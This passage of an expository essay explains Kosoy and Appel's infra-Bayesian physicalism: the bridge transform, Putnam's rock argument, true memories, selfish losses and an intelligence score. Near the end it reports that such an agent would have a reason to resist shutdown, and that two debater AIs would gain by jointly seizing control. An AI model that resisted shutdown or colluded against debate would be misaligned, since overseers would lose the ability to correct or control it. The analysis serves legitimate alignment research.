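- for every rule s that replaces each computational universe with some computational universe, the original hypothesis permits the distribution over pairs that we get when we replace y with s(y), keep α and x as they are, delete the cases in which s(y) is not in α, and then ignore α.

The second condition is the test from the calculator example. We change the mathematics in any way that α leaves open, keep the physics fixed, and check that the hypothesis still allows the combination. This test deletes cases, so the remaining probabilities may add up to less than 1. Kosoy and Appel therefore let their sets include these incomplete distributions. If a set contains a distribution, it also contains every distribution that gives no case a higher probability.

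### One program and one digit

Consider a single program that outputs 0 or 1. The agent knows nothing about the output, and the physical state is a single digit.

Suppose first that the digit copies the output, and that both are 0. If α contained both 0 and 1, we could let s turn every output into 1. The new output would be in α, so we would delete nothing and get output 1 with digit 0. The hypothesis excludes that pair, so α can contain only the actual output, and the program is certainly realised.

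If a fair coin sets the digit instead, we can change the output however we like without changing the digit's distribution. The hypothesis permits the result, so α can contain both outputs in every case. The upper probability that the program is not realised is then 1.

Now suppose the digit depends imperfectly on the output. If the output is 0, the digit is 0 with probability 0.9 and 1 with probability 0.1. If the output is 1, these probabilities are 0.3 and 0.7.

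| | digit is 0 | digit is 1 | total |
|---|---|---|---|
| output 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |
| output 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 |
| overlap (the smaller of the two) | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The total variation distance between two distributions is 1 minus their overlap, so here it is 0.6. The proofs for *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* show that the upper probability that the program is not realised equals the overlap, 0.4. The program is therefore realised with probability at least 0.6.

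The output can be open in at most 0.4 of all cases. If it were open in 0.35 of all cases, and the digit were 0 in these, turning every output into 1 would give the pair "output 1, digit 0" a probability of at least 0.35, but the hypothesis allows at most 0.3. Similarly, turning every output into 0 shows that the output can be open while the digit is 1 in at most 0.1 of all cases. These two limits add up to 0.4.

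We can also reach a probability of 0.4 that α contains both outputs. Suppose the output is 0. With probability 0.3 the digit is 0 and α contains both outputs, and with probability 0.1 the digit is 1 and α again contains both. With the remaining probability of 0.6, the digit is 0 and α contains only output 0. If we change every output to 1, we delete the 0.6, because α doesn't contain 1 there, and keep the 0.3 and 0.1. The hypothesis permits this because, for output 1, it allows up to 0.3 for digit 0 and up to 0.7 for digit 1.

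The same probabilities would arise if the digit copied the program's output 60 percent of the time and a process unrelated to the program set it the other 40 percent, choosing 0 three times out of four.

When there is more than one program, the physical state can fix how their outputs are related without fixing any single output. Suppose that the digit is 1 if programs A and B have the same output and 0 otherwise. Then α contains two of the four computational universes, and neither program is realised, because either output could be different if the other were different too. A state can also partially realise a program, for example by recording only whether the thousandth digit of π is even. This is why the transform returns sets of computational universes and not a list of running programs.

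### Looking more closely

A finer description of the same world can reveal programs that a coarser one does not. In the example with probabilities 0.9 and 0.3, suppose a closer look reveals a ten-sided die inside the device that sets the digit. If the die shows 1, the digit is the opposite of the program's output. If it shows 2 or 3, the digit is 0 whatever the output. If it shows 4 to 10, the digit copies the output.

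These rules produce the earlier probabilities. With output 0, for example, the digit is 1 only if the die shows 1, which happens a tenth of the time. But if the physical state includes the die as well as the digit, the two outputs lead to the same state only when the die shows 2 or 3, so the upper probability that the program is not realised falls from 0.4 to 0.2.

Uncertainty about the wiring has a similar effect. Suppose the digit is equally likely to copy the output or reverse it. The program is certainly realised under either assumption alone, but if we mix the two, the digit no longer reveals the output, and the program may not be realised at all. If the physical state also records which wiring the device has, the program is certainly realised again. An observer in Gonda and colleagues' model has the same problem when the starting state of the measuring device is unknown.

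Kosoy and Appel prove that adding detail to the physical description never makes a program less certain to be realised. Some details make no difference. For example, adding a photograph of the digit reveals no further programs, because the photograph depends on the output only through the digit.

The transform can't establish that a program is not running. A set α that contains only the actual computational universe always passes the test, because any change to the mathematics leads outside α, and we delete those cases. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* notes that the upper probability that a program is realised is therefore always 1, so it calculates the upper probability that something is not realised.

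Kosoy justifies this by arguing that any description might be a coarse version of a finer one. For all we know, something beneath the quantum fields encodes a great many suffering people. It is reasonable not to treat a lack of evidence at one level as proof about every level below it, but the result is extreme. Even a complete list of what every known particle in a spoon is doing would not establish that the spoon isn't running a chess program. This position also leads to the monotonicity principle, a controversial restriction on what such an agent can want.

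*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) therefore proposes a "conservative" bridge transform. Roughly speaking, it keeps only the distributions whose sets α are as large as the test allows, so an agent using it can establish that a program is not running. The drawback is that learning more can lead the agent to accept a possibility it had ruled out, whereas with the original transform additional knowledge can only remove possibilities. Suppose there is one program and only one possible physical state. An agent that knows nothing about the program's output concludes that the program is definitely not running. If it then works out that the output is 0, it concludes that the program is running.

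Neither version is final. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* remarks that testing every possible rule s "doesn't feel fully principled". A computational universe consists of the outputs of separate programs, but the definition lets s exchange whole universes arbitrarily, without regard to this structure. Kosoy and Appel defend the definition mainly by its consequences, such as the theorem about finer descriptions. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* suggests strengthening the case by listing the properties that a bridge transform should have and proving that only one operation has them all.

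### Why one distribution is not enough

To see whether ordinary probabilities are enough for this, suppose an agent gives each output of a program a probability of ½, and a fair coin sets the physical digit independently. This belief is a single distribution, with a probability of ¼ for each combination of output and digit. The digit has nothing to do with the program, so we would like to conclude that the program need not be running.

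The test prevents this. Suppose both outputs are open in some of the cases with output 0. Changing the output to 1 in those cases would raise the probability of output 1 above ½, but the hypothesis requires it to be exactly ½. So both outputs can't be open in any of the cases with output 0, and the same argument applies to output 1. Every complete distribution in the transformed belief therefore has the program running all the time, although nothing in the world depends on it.

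An imprecise belief avoids this if, for every probability between 0 and 1, it includes a distribution that gives output 1 that probability. We can then move probability from one output to the other and stay within the belief's set of distributions. In this framework, being 50 percent sure of each output is therefore very different from having no idea what the output is.

The problem is most obvious when an agent is certain of a program's output. If its hypothesis includes 2 + 2 = 4, the program that adds 2 and 2 counts as running in every physical state, even that of a world containing only a spoon. The transform gives interesting results only for outputs that the hypothesis leaves open.

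### Can a rock run every program?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) asks what principled difference, if any, there is between a rock and a calculator. In 1988, Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system runs every program of a certain simple type. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers 1996) sets out the argument using a rock between 12:00 and 12:07 and a machine without inputs that alternates between two states, A and B. The rock is never in exactly the same total state twice, so we can label its states in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes "A" and its states in the other minutes "B". Under these labels the rock has gone through ABABABA, as the machine would. The same method works for any machine without inputs. If running the right program of this type were enough to have a mind, rocks would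 have minds.

Chalmers replied that running a program takes more than going through one sequence of states. The transitions have to be reliable, so that the rock would also go from A to B in other circumstances, and there have to be physical counterparts for states of the machine that never come up. He then showed that this requirement is easy to meet. The rock needs a "clock", a part that always goes through the same series of states, and a "dial", a part that stays in whatever position it is put in. Each dial position gives a separate reliable series, and the spare ones can stand for the machine's unused states. So any system with a clock and a dial runs every machine that has no inputs. Chalmers concluded that theories of the mind need a richer class of machines, for which the requirement is much harder to meet.

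The problem persists even under a demanding causal definition of implementation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a recent result that, under mild conditions, every neural network implements every algorithm in this sense if any mapping between the two is allowed.

Chalmers asks what would happen if the rock were in a different state and the mathematics stayed the same. With the bridge transform, Kosoy and Appel ask whether the rock would be different if the mathematics were. Consider a program that computes the thousandth digit of π, and an agent that doesn't know this digit. Under any ordinary theory of rocks, the rock has the same distribution of states whatever the digit is, so the overlap is complete and the agent has no reason to think that the rock runs the program. Adding a clock and a dial doesn't help, because they go through the same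 series of states whatever the program outputs. In Putnam's construction, a different program would have changed the labels but not the rock, which seems to be the flaw in the argument.

The transform removes Putnam's proof that the rock runs every program, but it does not refute the conclusion, because it never establishes that a program is not running.

The dependence also has to come from the hypothesis. A theory could make the positions of the rock's grains depend on the thousandth digit of π, and by that theory the rock would run the program. The transform allows such theories, but they have to contain the program and a rule for turning its output into positions of grains. This makes them long, so a prior that favours simple hypotheses gives them little weight. That is progress over Putnam's labels, which carry no such penalty, but it depends on a prior that Kosoy and Appel haven't yet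 specified.

The reply is weakest where the program's output is already known. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) defends a more modest claim than Putnam's, that over a limited time every open system goes through the states a machine passes through on one particular run. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) still uses this argument against the view that the right computation is enough for consciousness. Labelling the system's states in Bishop's way requires knowing the whole run in advance. But an agent whose hypothesis already contains the whole run will count it as realised in every physical state, so for that agent even a world containing only a rock realises the run.

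Kosoy and Appel's notion of a realised program is also broader than the usual notion of a running one. They count a program as realised if the world contains its answer, even if no mechanism is computing it now. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) argues that a rock does not run a mind's program because it wouldn't respond as the mind would if someone intervened on its states. A sheet of paper with the thousandth digit of π printed on it fails this test too. But in Kosoy and Appel's sense, the paper realises the program that computes the digit, because a correct printer would have printed something else if the digit had been different.

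This breadth resolves a standard puzzle. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) describes a device that computes either the logical AND or the logical OR of its inputs, depending on how its user reads the signals. It seems arbitrary to say which one it really computes, and the bridge transform doesn't require a choice. Each function can be computed from the other by exchanging 0 and 1 in the inputs and the output, so if the hypothesis includes this piece of logic, a state that fixes one function's output also fixes the other's. A theory of computers should probably distinguish between a processor and a printout, but the distinction may not matter for finding out which mathematical facts the world contains.

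### Are realised facts objective?

*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) reports that some philosophers have concluded from the rock argument that what a system computes depends entirely on an interpreter. Infra-Bayesian physicalism is meant to describe the world without giving any observer a special role. But the bridge transform starts from a hypothesis, which is somebody's belief. Kosoy and Appel therefore ask whether there is an objective fact about which programs are realised.

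At first sight, which programs are realised depends on what the agent knows, because any mathematical fact included in the hypothesis is automatically realised. Take the earlier example of the digit that records whether programs A and B agree. For an agent that knows neither output, neither program is realised. Another agent, looking at the same digit in the same world, may have worked out that B's output is 0. It can then infer A's output from the digit, so for this agent both programs are realised. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy, 2021) states a general theorem of this kind, which says that the transform can establish more about A if we treat B's output as part of the physical state than if we leave B out.

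Kosoy and Appel then argue that realised facts may be objective in some sense after all. The agent that knows B's output is part of the physical world, and its knowledge is recorded somewhere, for example in its brain. A full description of the world includes this record and the digit, which together determine both outputs. Once this agent has learned a fact, another agent that knows the first is rational should agree that the world realises that fact. Kosoy and Appel suggest looking for theorems about when such agents must agree. They consider this important for AI alignment, because a user and an AI that disagree about what is realised would also disagree about how good an outcome is.

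This reply works well for facts that somebody in the world learns, particularly if a physical state is a complete history, but it doesn't help with a world in which nobody learns anything. An agent considering a universe containing only a rock still has to count the sum of 2 and 2 as realised there, because the agent's own hypothesis includes the answer, even though that universe contains no record of it. The reply also assumes that what the agent has learned is true.

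Claims can be relative to a hypothesis and still be substantive. *Computation in Context* (2024) makes a similar argument about computers. Even if every system runs every program under some interpretation, a claim about what it runs under one specific interpretation can be fully substantive. In the die example, once the hypothesis is given, the description of the physical state determines whether the value is 0.4 or 0.2.

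An exact rule also connects hypotheses that differ only in how much mathematics they include. Definitions of agency that depend on a frame of reference have no comparable rule. Kosoy and Appel prove that an agent that learns a mathematical fact gets the same answer whether it updates its hypothesis and applies the transform again, or removes from the old results every computational universe that contradicts the fact. Two agents that begin with the same beliefs about physics, and then tell each other everything they have learned about programs, will therefore agree on what is realised. This agreement is not guaranteed for agents that begin with different physical theories.

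## How are policies, observations and true memories recovered from running programs?

The bridge transform works for any program, so an agent can apply it to its own program. Kosoy and Appel represent an agent by its source code, a program G that takes a history as input and outputs an action. The agent takes a hypothesis about physics, works out which inputs, if any, the described world runs G on, and derives its first-person notions from the answer.

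An agent has observed a history h when the world runs G on h. Kosoy gave Filan the example of an agent that wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. The agent compares the case where G outputs "lift the left hand" when given the red room as input with the case where it outputs "lift the right hand". If the hypothesis implies a different physical world in each case, it predicts that the agent will see the red room. If it implies the same world in both cases, nothing in that world depends on what the agent would do in a red room, so there is no reason to think the agent is ever in one. This test doesn't need a bridge rule listing the physical events that count as seeing red.

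The agent's policy is the table of G's outputs, with one row for each history. Every computational universe already contains such a table. An agent that has not yet decided does not know its own table, just as someone may not know the product of 83 and 89. To consider a policy, the agent looks at the computational universes in which G's outputs match that policy.

### A planted past

Suppose a robot acts three times, and a lamp shows red or green after each of the first two actions. Each time it acts, the robot can wait, open a left box or open a right box. G then has 43 possible inputs: the empty history, 6 histories with one action and one colour, and 36 with two of each. The robot's policy is to wait twice, then open the left box if the lamp was red both times and the right box otherwise.

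In this world the lamp is green both times. Elsewhere, someone builds a second robot with the same program and loads it with the false memory "wait, red, wait, red". The world therefore runs G on four inputs.

| input to G | who runs it | output |
|---|---|---|
| nothing yet | first robot | wait |
| wait, green | first robot | wait |
| wait, green, wait, green | first robot | open right |
| wait, red, wait, red | second robot | open left |

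Kosoy and Appel count a history h as a true memory if it meets two conditions. As before, α is the set of computational universes compatible with the physical state, and y is the actual one.

- Wherever h records that the agent took action a after an earlier history g, G outputs a on g in every member of α. In other words, the world also runs G on every earlier part of h, and G's outputs match the recorded actions.
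- At least one complete history that begins with h is consistent with y. This excludes histories in which the agent's computer has reported a false result.

The first robot's memories pass. The second robot's memory fails because one of its earlier parts is "wait, red", and the world never runs G on that input. A planted memory that began with "open left" would also fail, because when the world runs G on the empty history, the output is to wait.

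The definition is more permissive than the everyday notion of a true memory. Suppose the prankster had planted only "wait, red". The only earlier part of this memory is the empty history, on which the first robot ran G and waited, so the memory counts as true. By this definition, the second robot has seen a red lamp, although no lamp in its world was ever red, because seeing red is just running G on that input. Kosoy told Filan that on this view there is no difference between a thing and a simulation of it. The continuity of memory is also logical, not physical, so a robot that is switched off overnight and resumes with the same history has no gap in its memory.

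Somebody can also supply the missing step by running G on "wait, red" in another city, or a year later. The planted memory of two red lamps then becomes true, because the definition does not restrict where or in what order the runs happen.

If we replace the thermostat's one-digit register with a log of everything it has seen and done, we can now separate its true memories from its false ones. In a world that begins with a warm reading already in the log, nothing ever runs the thermostat's program on the log as it stood before that reading, so the memory is false. If the reading came from a warm room, that earlier run took place and the memory is true. This criterion needs facts about the past that the present state does not contain, just as Wolpert and Kipper had to know that a recording device was once in its ready state. The agent can't check it by introspection, because the prankster's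 robot runs the same program on the same input as a robot that really saw two red lamps.

With the original bridge transform, nobody can be certain that a program is not running, so nobody can rule out that the missing run took place somewhere. Within the agent's own history, the only conclusive evidence that the memory is false is a recorded action that differs from G's actual output, or a false computer report.

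Boltzmann brains are a harder case. A single brain that forms by chance with your memories fails the test, because nothing ran your program on the earlier parts. But a universe that lasts long enough to produce one such brain would probably produce others, including some that run the program on each earlier part. All these accidental memories would then count as true. Kosoy and Appel partly answer such hypotheses. If a universe runs the agent on nearly every input, the agent's choice of policy usually makes little difference there, so the hypothesis has little influence on its decisions. This gives the agent a reason to ignore such a universe when it acts, but no evidence that it isn't in one.

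### Which runs is the agent answerable for?

Kosoy and Appel's agents try to minimise a loss, which is a number that measures how bad an outcome is. To evaluate a policy π, the agent keeps the part of its transformed belief that is consistent with following π, and finds the highest expected loss that this part allows. It then chooses the policy for which this figure is lowest. There are two versions of what it means to follow π:

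- Under the naive rule, G must output π(h) on every history h.
- Under the fair rule, G must output π(h) only if h meets the two conditions for a true memory.

To compare them, suppose the robot thinks two worlds are equally likely. In the red world, the lamp is red both times and there is no prankster. Opening the left box causes no loss, and opening the right box causes a loss of 1. The green world is the one above, with the prankster. There, the first robot opens the right box, which causes no loss. The second robot causes a loss of 3 if it opens the left box and none if it opens the right box. What should the policy be after two red lamps?

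| after two red lamps | loss in red world | loss in green world, naive rule | average, naive rule | loss in green world, fair rule | average, fair rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| open left | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| open right | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 3 | 2 |

Under the naive rule, the robot opens the right box after seeing two red lamps, even though it would open the left one if it trusted its memory. Under the fair rule, the policy does not determine what the second robot does, because that robot's memory is false. The evaluation therefore assigns the second robot the worst-case loss of 3 under every policy. This loss no longer affects the comparison, so the robot opens the left box.

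Kosoy and Appel prefer the fair rule because an agent must trust its own memory to learn. Under the naive rule, any memory of an experiment might have been planted, so an experiment can't settle which world the agent is in. Under the fair rule, the lamp does settle it, so after two red lamps the robot acts as if it had known from the start that it was in the red world.

In this example, the fair rule leads to the worse policy by the agent's own standard. The two robots run the same program on the same input, so a program that opens the right box after two red lamps does so in both worlds, and its true average loss is 0.5. The second robot's behaviour depends on G, but the fair rule is designed to ignore this dependence.

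An agent using the naive rule can still learn in some cases. If the prankster turns up in only a fraction p of green worlds, opening the left box has an average loss of 1.5p, while opening the right box still has a loss of 0.5. A naive agent therefore trusts its memory whenever p is below one third. But it has no guarantee that holds regardless of how many copies somebody plants or how much damage they can do. The case for the fair rule depends on how much such a guarantee is worth, and a designer who expected planted copies to be common and dangerous might reasonably prefer the naive rule.

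The condition on the computer has the same purpose. Kosoy and Appel assume that the agent can run programs on an external computer and read the results. Suppose it tests whether 91 is prime and the computer wrongly returns yes. No correct computational universe is consistent with this history, so under the fair rule the agent is not answerable for what it does next. If it were answerable, it could never rely on a computed result, because it would always have to allow for copies with broken computers. The condition refers to the true outputs of programs, so an agent that can't factor 91 doesn't know whether it is answerable for its next action.

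### How well supported is the fair rule?

Kosoy and Appel call their definition tentative because they had only one result in its favour. They showed that the fair evaluation of a policy depends only on what the policy does in situations it could get into. To see why, suppose G follows π on all true memories, and let h be a true memory. Every earlier part g of h is also a true memory, so G's output on g is π(g). That output is also the action h records right after g. The actions recorded in h are therefore the ones π would take, so h is a history that π could produce.

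The robot's policy is to wait twice, so it can produce only 7 of the 43 histories: the empty one, two with one colour and four with two colours. The fair rule ignores the other 36 rows of the table, but they can all matter under the naive rule because somebody could start a copy with any of those histories in its memory.

This property is sensible, but it does not show that agents using the fair rule learn well. Kosoy told Filan that the article contains no bounds on an agent's losses, although the ideas suggest some simple ones. For example, if an agent can find out which universe it is in through an experiment that loses it almost nothing, its total loss should be about the same as if it had known from the start. The same should hold for a mathematical fact that the agent can compute without loss. In April 2025, *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* still listed the missing learning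 theory as the largest gap in the framework. It also noted that formal guarantees and learning require assumptions such as an uncorrupted memory.

Kosoy has since sketched a definition of learning that narrows the problem. An agent generally can't learn about physics by trial and error, because one bad experiment may do irreversible harm. It can learn about mathematics this way if it has a reliable computer and can ignore the side effects of running programs. Under this definition, the policy applies only to copies of the learning program that are actually connected to such a computer. The agent now has to trust the computer's reports instead.

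### What a selfish agent wants

In the agent-environment model, a reward or loss depends on the agent's actions and observations, while in infra-Bayesian physicalism it depends on which programs the world runs and what they output. An agent can therefore care about people it never sees, if it cares about the programs that represent them. A selfish agent cares about the inputs on which the world runs its own source code, G. In Kosoy's example, the agent wants the world to run G with an input that describes a nice bath and tasty food.

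To define a selfish loss exactly, Kosoy and Appel first define experienced histories. The agent has experienced h followed by action a if h is a true memory and the world also runs G on h, with output a. The definition of a true memory concerns only the earlier parts of h, so it does not require the world to run G on h itself.

Let L(d) be the loss that the agent-environment model would assign to a complete history d, which runs from the first action to the last. The selfish loss is then

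L_phys(y, α) = min over experienced histories ha of ( max over complete histories d that begin with ha of L(d) ).

For each experienced history, the agent assumes the worst possible continuation. It then takes the best of these results.

In the green world without the prankster, the robot has three experienced histories: "wait", "wait, green, wait", and the complete history in which it opens the right box. Suppose L is 0 if the robot ends by opening the right box after two green lamps, and 1 if it opens the left box. The complete history has only itself as a continuation, so the selfish loss is 0. If a falling shelf destroys the robot after its second action, only the first two experienced histories remain. Both could have continued with two green lamps and the left box, so the selfish loss is 1. When this agent is destroyed, its loss is that of the worst life it could have led from that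 point.

When several copies of the agent have different histories, the formula uses the best-off one. Kosoy and Appel admit that the formula is somewhat arbitrary. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* revises the framework to allow many other kinds of selfish loss for an agent with several copies.

Planted memories have no value to a selfish agent of this type. If somebody starts a copy of it with false memories of a long and happy life, the copy has not experienced that history, so the history can't reduce the loss. But a simulation counts in full if it starts G from the empty history and takes it through the same life one step at a time.

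### Getting the standard model back

A replacement for the agent-environment model should agree with it in the cases that model was meant for. To check this, Kosoy and Appel translate an ordinary model into their framework. The only programs on their list are G applied to each possible history, so a computational universe is a policy. A physical state is a complete history. The hypothesis places no constraints on the policy and uses the ordinary model to determine which complete histories each policy can produce, and with what probabilities.

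Now suppose the complete history is "wait, green, wait, green, open right". It fixes three rows of the robot's table and allows any entries in the other 40. Each row has three possible actions, so α can contain 3^40 policies. The three fixed rows are those for the inputs the robot received, and the experienced histories are the successive stages of its actual history. The selfish loss is therefore L of that history, as in the ordinary model.

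The proofs for *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* turn this into a general theorem. With the fair rule and the selfish loss, every policy has exactly the same expected loss as in the original model. If the original model contains a set of possible environments instead of one, both figures are the worst case over that set. The theorem has two conditions:

- What the environment does may depend on the actions the agent has taken, but not on what its policy would have done in other histories.
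- The model never predicts a false report from the agent's computer.

A second theorem extends this to a computer that runs other programs, provided their outputs are independent of the agent's policy.

The first condition excludes environments that simulate the agent. Suppose a predictor works out what the robot would do if the lamp were red both times. It runs G on the empty history, then on "wait, red", then on "wait, red, wait, red", and fills the boxes according to the result. The lamp is then green both times. In the ordinary model only the green history happened, but in Kosoy and Appel's framework the robot has also experienced the red history, and its memories of that history are true because the predictor skipped no step. If the green history has a loss of 0.6 and the red one 0.1, the ordinary loss is 0.6 and the selfish loss is 0.1.

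An agent that uses its computer to simulate itself is in the same position and should expect to experience the simulations. Kosoy and Appel describe the disagreement about predictors as an artefact that agents with unselfish aims should be able to avoid, and leave this for later work. The disagreement is not a mathematical error, though. Anyone who accepts that observing an input consists only of running G on it should also accept that the robot saw the red lamp. Someone who finds this absurd has a reason to doubt the definition of observing, and adjusting the loss function would not remove that doubt.

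### What is still given

The framework must agree with the standard model, but the translation also shows that it keeps parts of that model. The sets of possible actions and observations are still given, although they now belong to G rather than to the physics. Someone must also specify which parts of G's input record actions and which record observations. This division matters because the test for a true memory compares recorded actions with G's outputs but makes no such comparison for recorded observations. Relabelling an action as an observation could therefore let a false memory pass the test.

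The input is also always a complete history. A real thermostat stores only one earlier reading, so its state does not determine which earlier parts to check. A policy for such a device would have to assign actions to memory states.

The largest assumption is G itself. Kosoy told Filan that programs can easily know their own source code through quining, a standard technique for obtaining a copy of it. People can't do this, and most existing robots don't.

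Kosoy later gave separate answers for the two ways of using the theory. Someone who uses it as advice does not need to know their own code. They follow a procedure that has access to its own code and give it their beliefs and aims, which amounts to running an ideal agent inside themselves. Kosoy also noted that more than one program may satisfy the self-reference, and the theory can then give different advice for each.

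If we use the theory to describe an agent, only the person describing it has to know the code. Kosoy and Appel define a score for this purpose. They find the probability that a policy drawn at random from some baseline does at least as well as G. The score is the negative base-2 logarithm of this probability, so if the probability is 1 in 1,024, G scores 10 bits.

The first answer solves the practical problem but changes whose memories the theory recovers. Someone who adopted the procedure yesterday did not run it as a child, so a history that listed their childhood memories as the procedure's past observations and actions would be false by the definition. Those memories would have to enter as one large initial observation, and the criterion does not test whether that observation is accurate. The second answer needs no such adjustment, but somebody must already have decided which program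 in the physical world to call G, and any program that maps histories to actions can receive a score.

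## Must an agent be assumed to exist?

A theory can refer to a program without claiming that anything runs it. We can write down a chess program and then ask whether any computer in the world is running it. Saying that a theory "assumes an agent" can therefore mean three different things:

- the world contains the agent;
- somebody has specified the agent's program or its options;
- somebody has chosen to describe the world from that agent's point of view.

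The agent-environment model assumes all of this. A Cartesian frame can include worlds without the agent, as the meteor example showed, but it treats choice as a primitive and needs a set of options. A hypothesis in infra-Bayesian physicalism makes none of these assumptions. It relates the outputs of some list of programs to the physical state, and the agent's program G need not be on the list. But to choose a policy with such a hypothesis, the list must contain G on every history, and someone must have specified that G's outputs are the ones to be chosen. Kosoy and Appel's theory of decisions therefore doesn't require the agent to exist, but it does require a specified program and a point of view.

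### Existence as a hypothesis

A physicalist hypothesis may describe a world that never runs G, runs it once, or runs it many times. Kosoy and Appel argue that hypotheses that make the agent's existence likely gain an advantage because they have more influence on its choices.

For example, suppose an agent gives equal weight to two theories of how minds arise. Under theory A, the world runs G with probability 0.9, and under theory B with probability 0.01. The agent can prepare for A, which reduces its loss by 1 if A is true, or prepare for B, which reduces its loss by 10 if B is true. In a world without the agent, its policy changes nothing. Preparing for A therefore reduces the average loss by ½ × 0.9 × 1 = 0.45, and preparing for B reduces it by ½ × 0.01 × 10 = 0.05, so the agent prepares for A. An agent that assumed it existed would leave out the factors 0.9 and 0.01, get 0.5 for A and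 5 for B, and prepare for B.

The two theories still have equal weight in the agent's prior, but the agent acts as if A were ninety times as likely as B. If its only task is to state a probability for A, and its loss is the squared error, it does best by stating 0.9/0.91, or about 0.99. The agent can therefore count its own origins as evidence, which AIXI can't do.

Universes that run the agent on nearly every input usually have little influence on its choices, but *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* notes an exception for losses that depend on actions but not on observations. Suppose an agent's only goal is never to press a certain button. Even in a universe that runs the agent on every possible input, its policy determines whether any copy presses the button, so this universe keeps its full influence. Kosoy and Appel consider such goals contrived.

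### Scoring a program from outside

Kosoy and Appel's "physicalist intelligence" scores how much of an agent any given program G is. The theorist supplies a prior over hypotheses, a loss function and a baseline distribution over policies. The score is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that a policy drawn from the baseline does at least as well as G's.

Suppose that G faces three situations with two possible actions in each, so it has eight possible policies, and that the baseline makes them equally likely. If G's policy is better than the other seven, a policy drawn from the baseline has a 1/8 probability of doing at least as well, and G scores 3 bits. If two other policies do at least as well as G's, it scores about 1.4 bits. If nothing in the world depends on what G would do, all eight policies have the same loss and G scores zero. The theorist therefore doesn't have to assume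 that G exists, because a program that makes no difference anywhere gets the lowest score.

The score depends on the goal the theorist supplies. If we give the thermostat the goal of switching exactly as its wiring makes it switch, no other policy does as well. Biehl and Virgo's definition has the same problem, but with this score the choice of baseline can limit it. Kosoy and Appel suggest a baseline that favours simple policies. If ten bits are enough to describe the thermostat's policy, the baseline gives that policy a probability of about 1 in 1,024, so the thermostat can't score much more than 10 bits whatever goal we assign. A long random table of actions could still get a high score if we gave it the goal of following the table. Kosoy thinks the score can be extended to cases where the goal and the prior are unknown, and this would presumably require penalising complicated goals.

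No program can serve as this theory's equivalent of AIXI, the perfect agent of the standard theory. The score isn't defined for uncomputable agents, and Kosoy and Appel see no obvious way to define a perfect physicalist agent. They expect that programs can score as high as we like if the theory allows unlimited time. Such a program would obtain its own source code and search through policies until it found one close enough to the best.

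The link between intelligence and length is also relevant to whether physicalism is a separate theory. For a selfish agent, one can restate physicalism as the agent-environment model with an unusual prior over environments. Describing this prior requires G's source code, which must be long if G scores high against a simple baseline. If the code takes 10,000 bits, an agent with Solomonoff's weights, such as AIXI, starts by giving the physicalist view a weight of roughly 2^(−10,000). AIXI considers every computable environment, but it would need an enormous amount of data to learn this view from experience. Kosoy and Appel find that the converse also holds, because translating an ordinary model into their framework requires G's code too. An intelligent physicalist therefore starts out almost certain that no boundary separates it from the world. One could remove this gap by measuring the length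 of every hypothesis relative to the agent's own code, but the theory would still depend on that code.

### Why running more programs can't make things worse

The original bridge transform can never rule out that a program is running. This restricts what an agent can want, because the agent judges each policy by the worst case its belief allows. If running some program would be bad, the belief always allows that the world runs it somewhere, so the agent counts that harm under every policy.

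Kosoy and Appel prove a precise version of this. Whatever loss function we give the agent, it behaves as if the loss of each situation were the highest loss among all situations where the world fixes at least the same facts about programs. They therefore require from the start that the loss never rises when the world fixes more of these facts, and they call this the monotonicity principle. In symbols, L(y, α) ≤ L(y, α′) whenever α is contained in α′, where y is the actual computational universe and α is the set of computational universes that the physical state leaves open.

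Kosoy explained it with an agent that has no memory and can have only two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. If we ignore cases where the world only partly fixes a program's output, there are four possibilities. The world runs the agent's program on the red room, on the green room, on both or on neither. The principle then requires:

- L(neither) ≥ L(red) and L(neither) ≥ L(green);
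- L(red) ≥ L(both) and L(green) ≥ L(both).

The agent may prefer green rooms to red ones or the reverse, but it must rank "neither" worst and "both" best. Now suppose we try to build an agent that would rather not exist than see a red room.

| what the world runs | loss we give the agent | loss the agent acts on |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.5 | 1 |
| red only | 1 | 1 |
| green only | 0 | 0.6 |
| both | 0.6 | 0.6 |

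For each row, the last column gives the highest loss in that row or in any row whose world runs the same programs and more. The agent no longer sees any advantage in not existing, because it can't rule out that a red room exists somewhere anyway. It also no longer minds if a red room is added to a world that already contains a green one.

For a selfish agent, death is therefore the worst possible outcome, and extra copies of itself are never bad. For an agent that cares about others, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything it cares about, and creating a world unconnected to this one does no harm, however much its inhabitants suffer. Kosoy and Appel point out that the selfish agent would have a reason to resist being shut down.

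Two such agents also can't have exactly opposite interests. If both L and −L satisfied the inequalities, all four losses would have to be equal. Kosoy concludes that the principle would undermine debate, a proposed safety method in which two AIs argue against each other and only one can win. Two physicalist debaters would do better to seize control together and then run each debater's program on an input saying it had won.

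### Four responses

Most people can imagine a world so bad that it would be better if nothing existed. In a later review of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy called the theory's conflict with such preferences the strongest objection to it, and said that every solution so far required "biting a strange philosophical bullet". The original article offered four responses, roughly in order of plausibility.

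Kosoy and Appel preferred to respond that perfect physicalists must obey the principle but humans aren't perfect physicalists. Evolution didn't have to make us that way, and people took many centuries to stop treating human minds as metaphysically special. This may explain why we have such preferences, but not what an ideal reasoner who shared them should do. Kosoy and Appel accept that we might then need a separate theory of agents who see themselves as special in a physical universe. Besides its physics, such an agent would need a theory of, for example, which of several copies it will turn out to be.

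They also considered that the formalism might be wrong. A simple fix would be to keep only the distributions in the transformed belief whose sets α are as large as possible. They rejected it because a finer description of the world would no longer be guaranteed to narrow down the possibilities, and they expected this to make it harder for the agent to learn.

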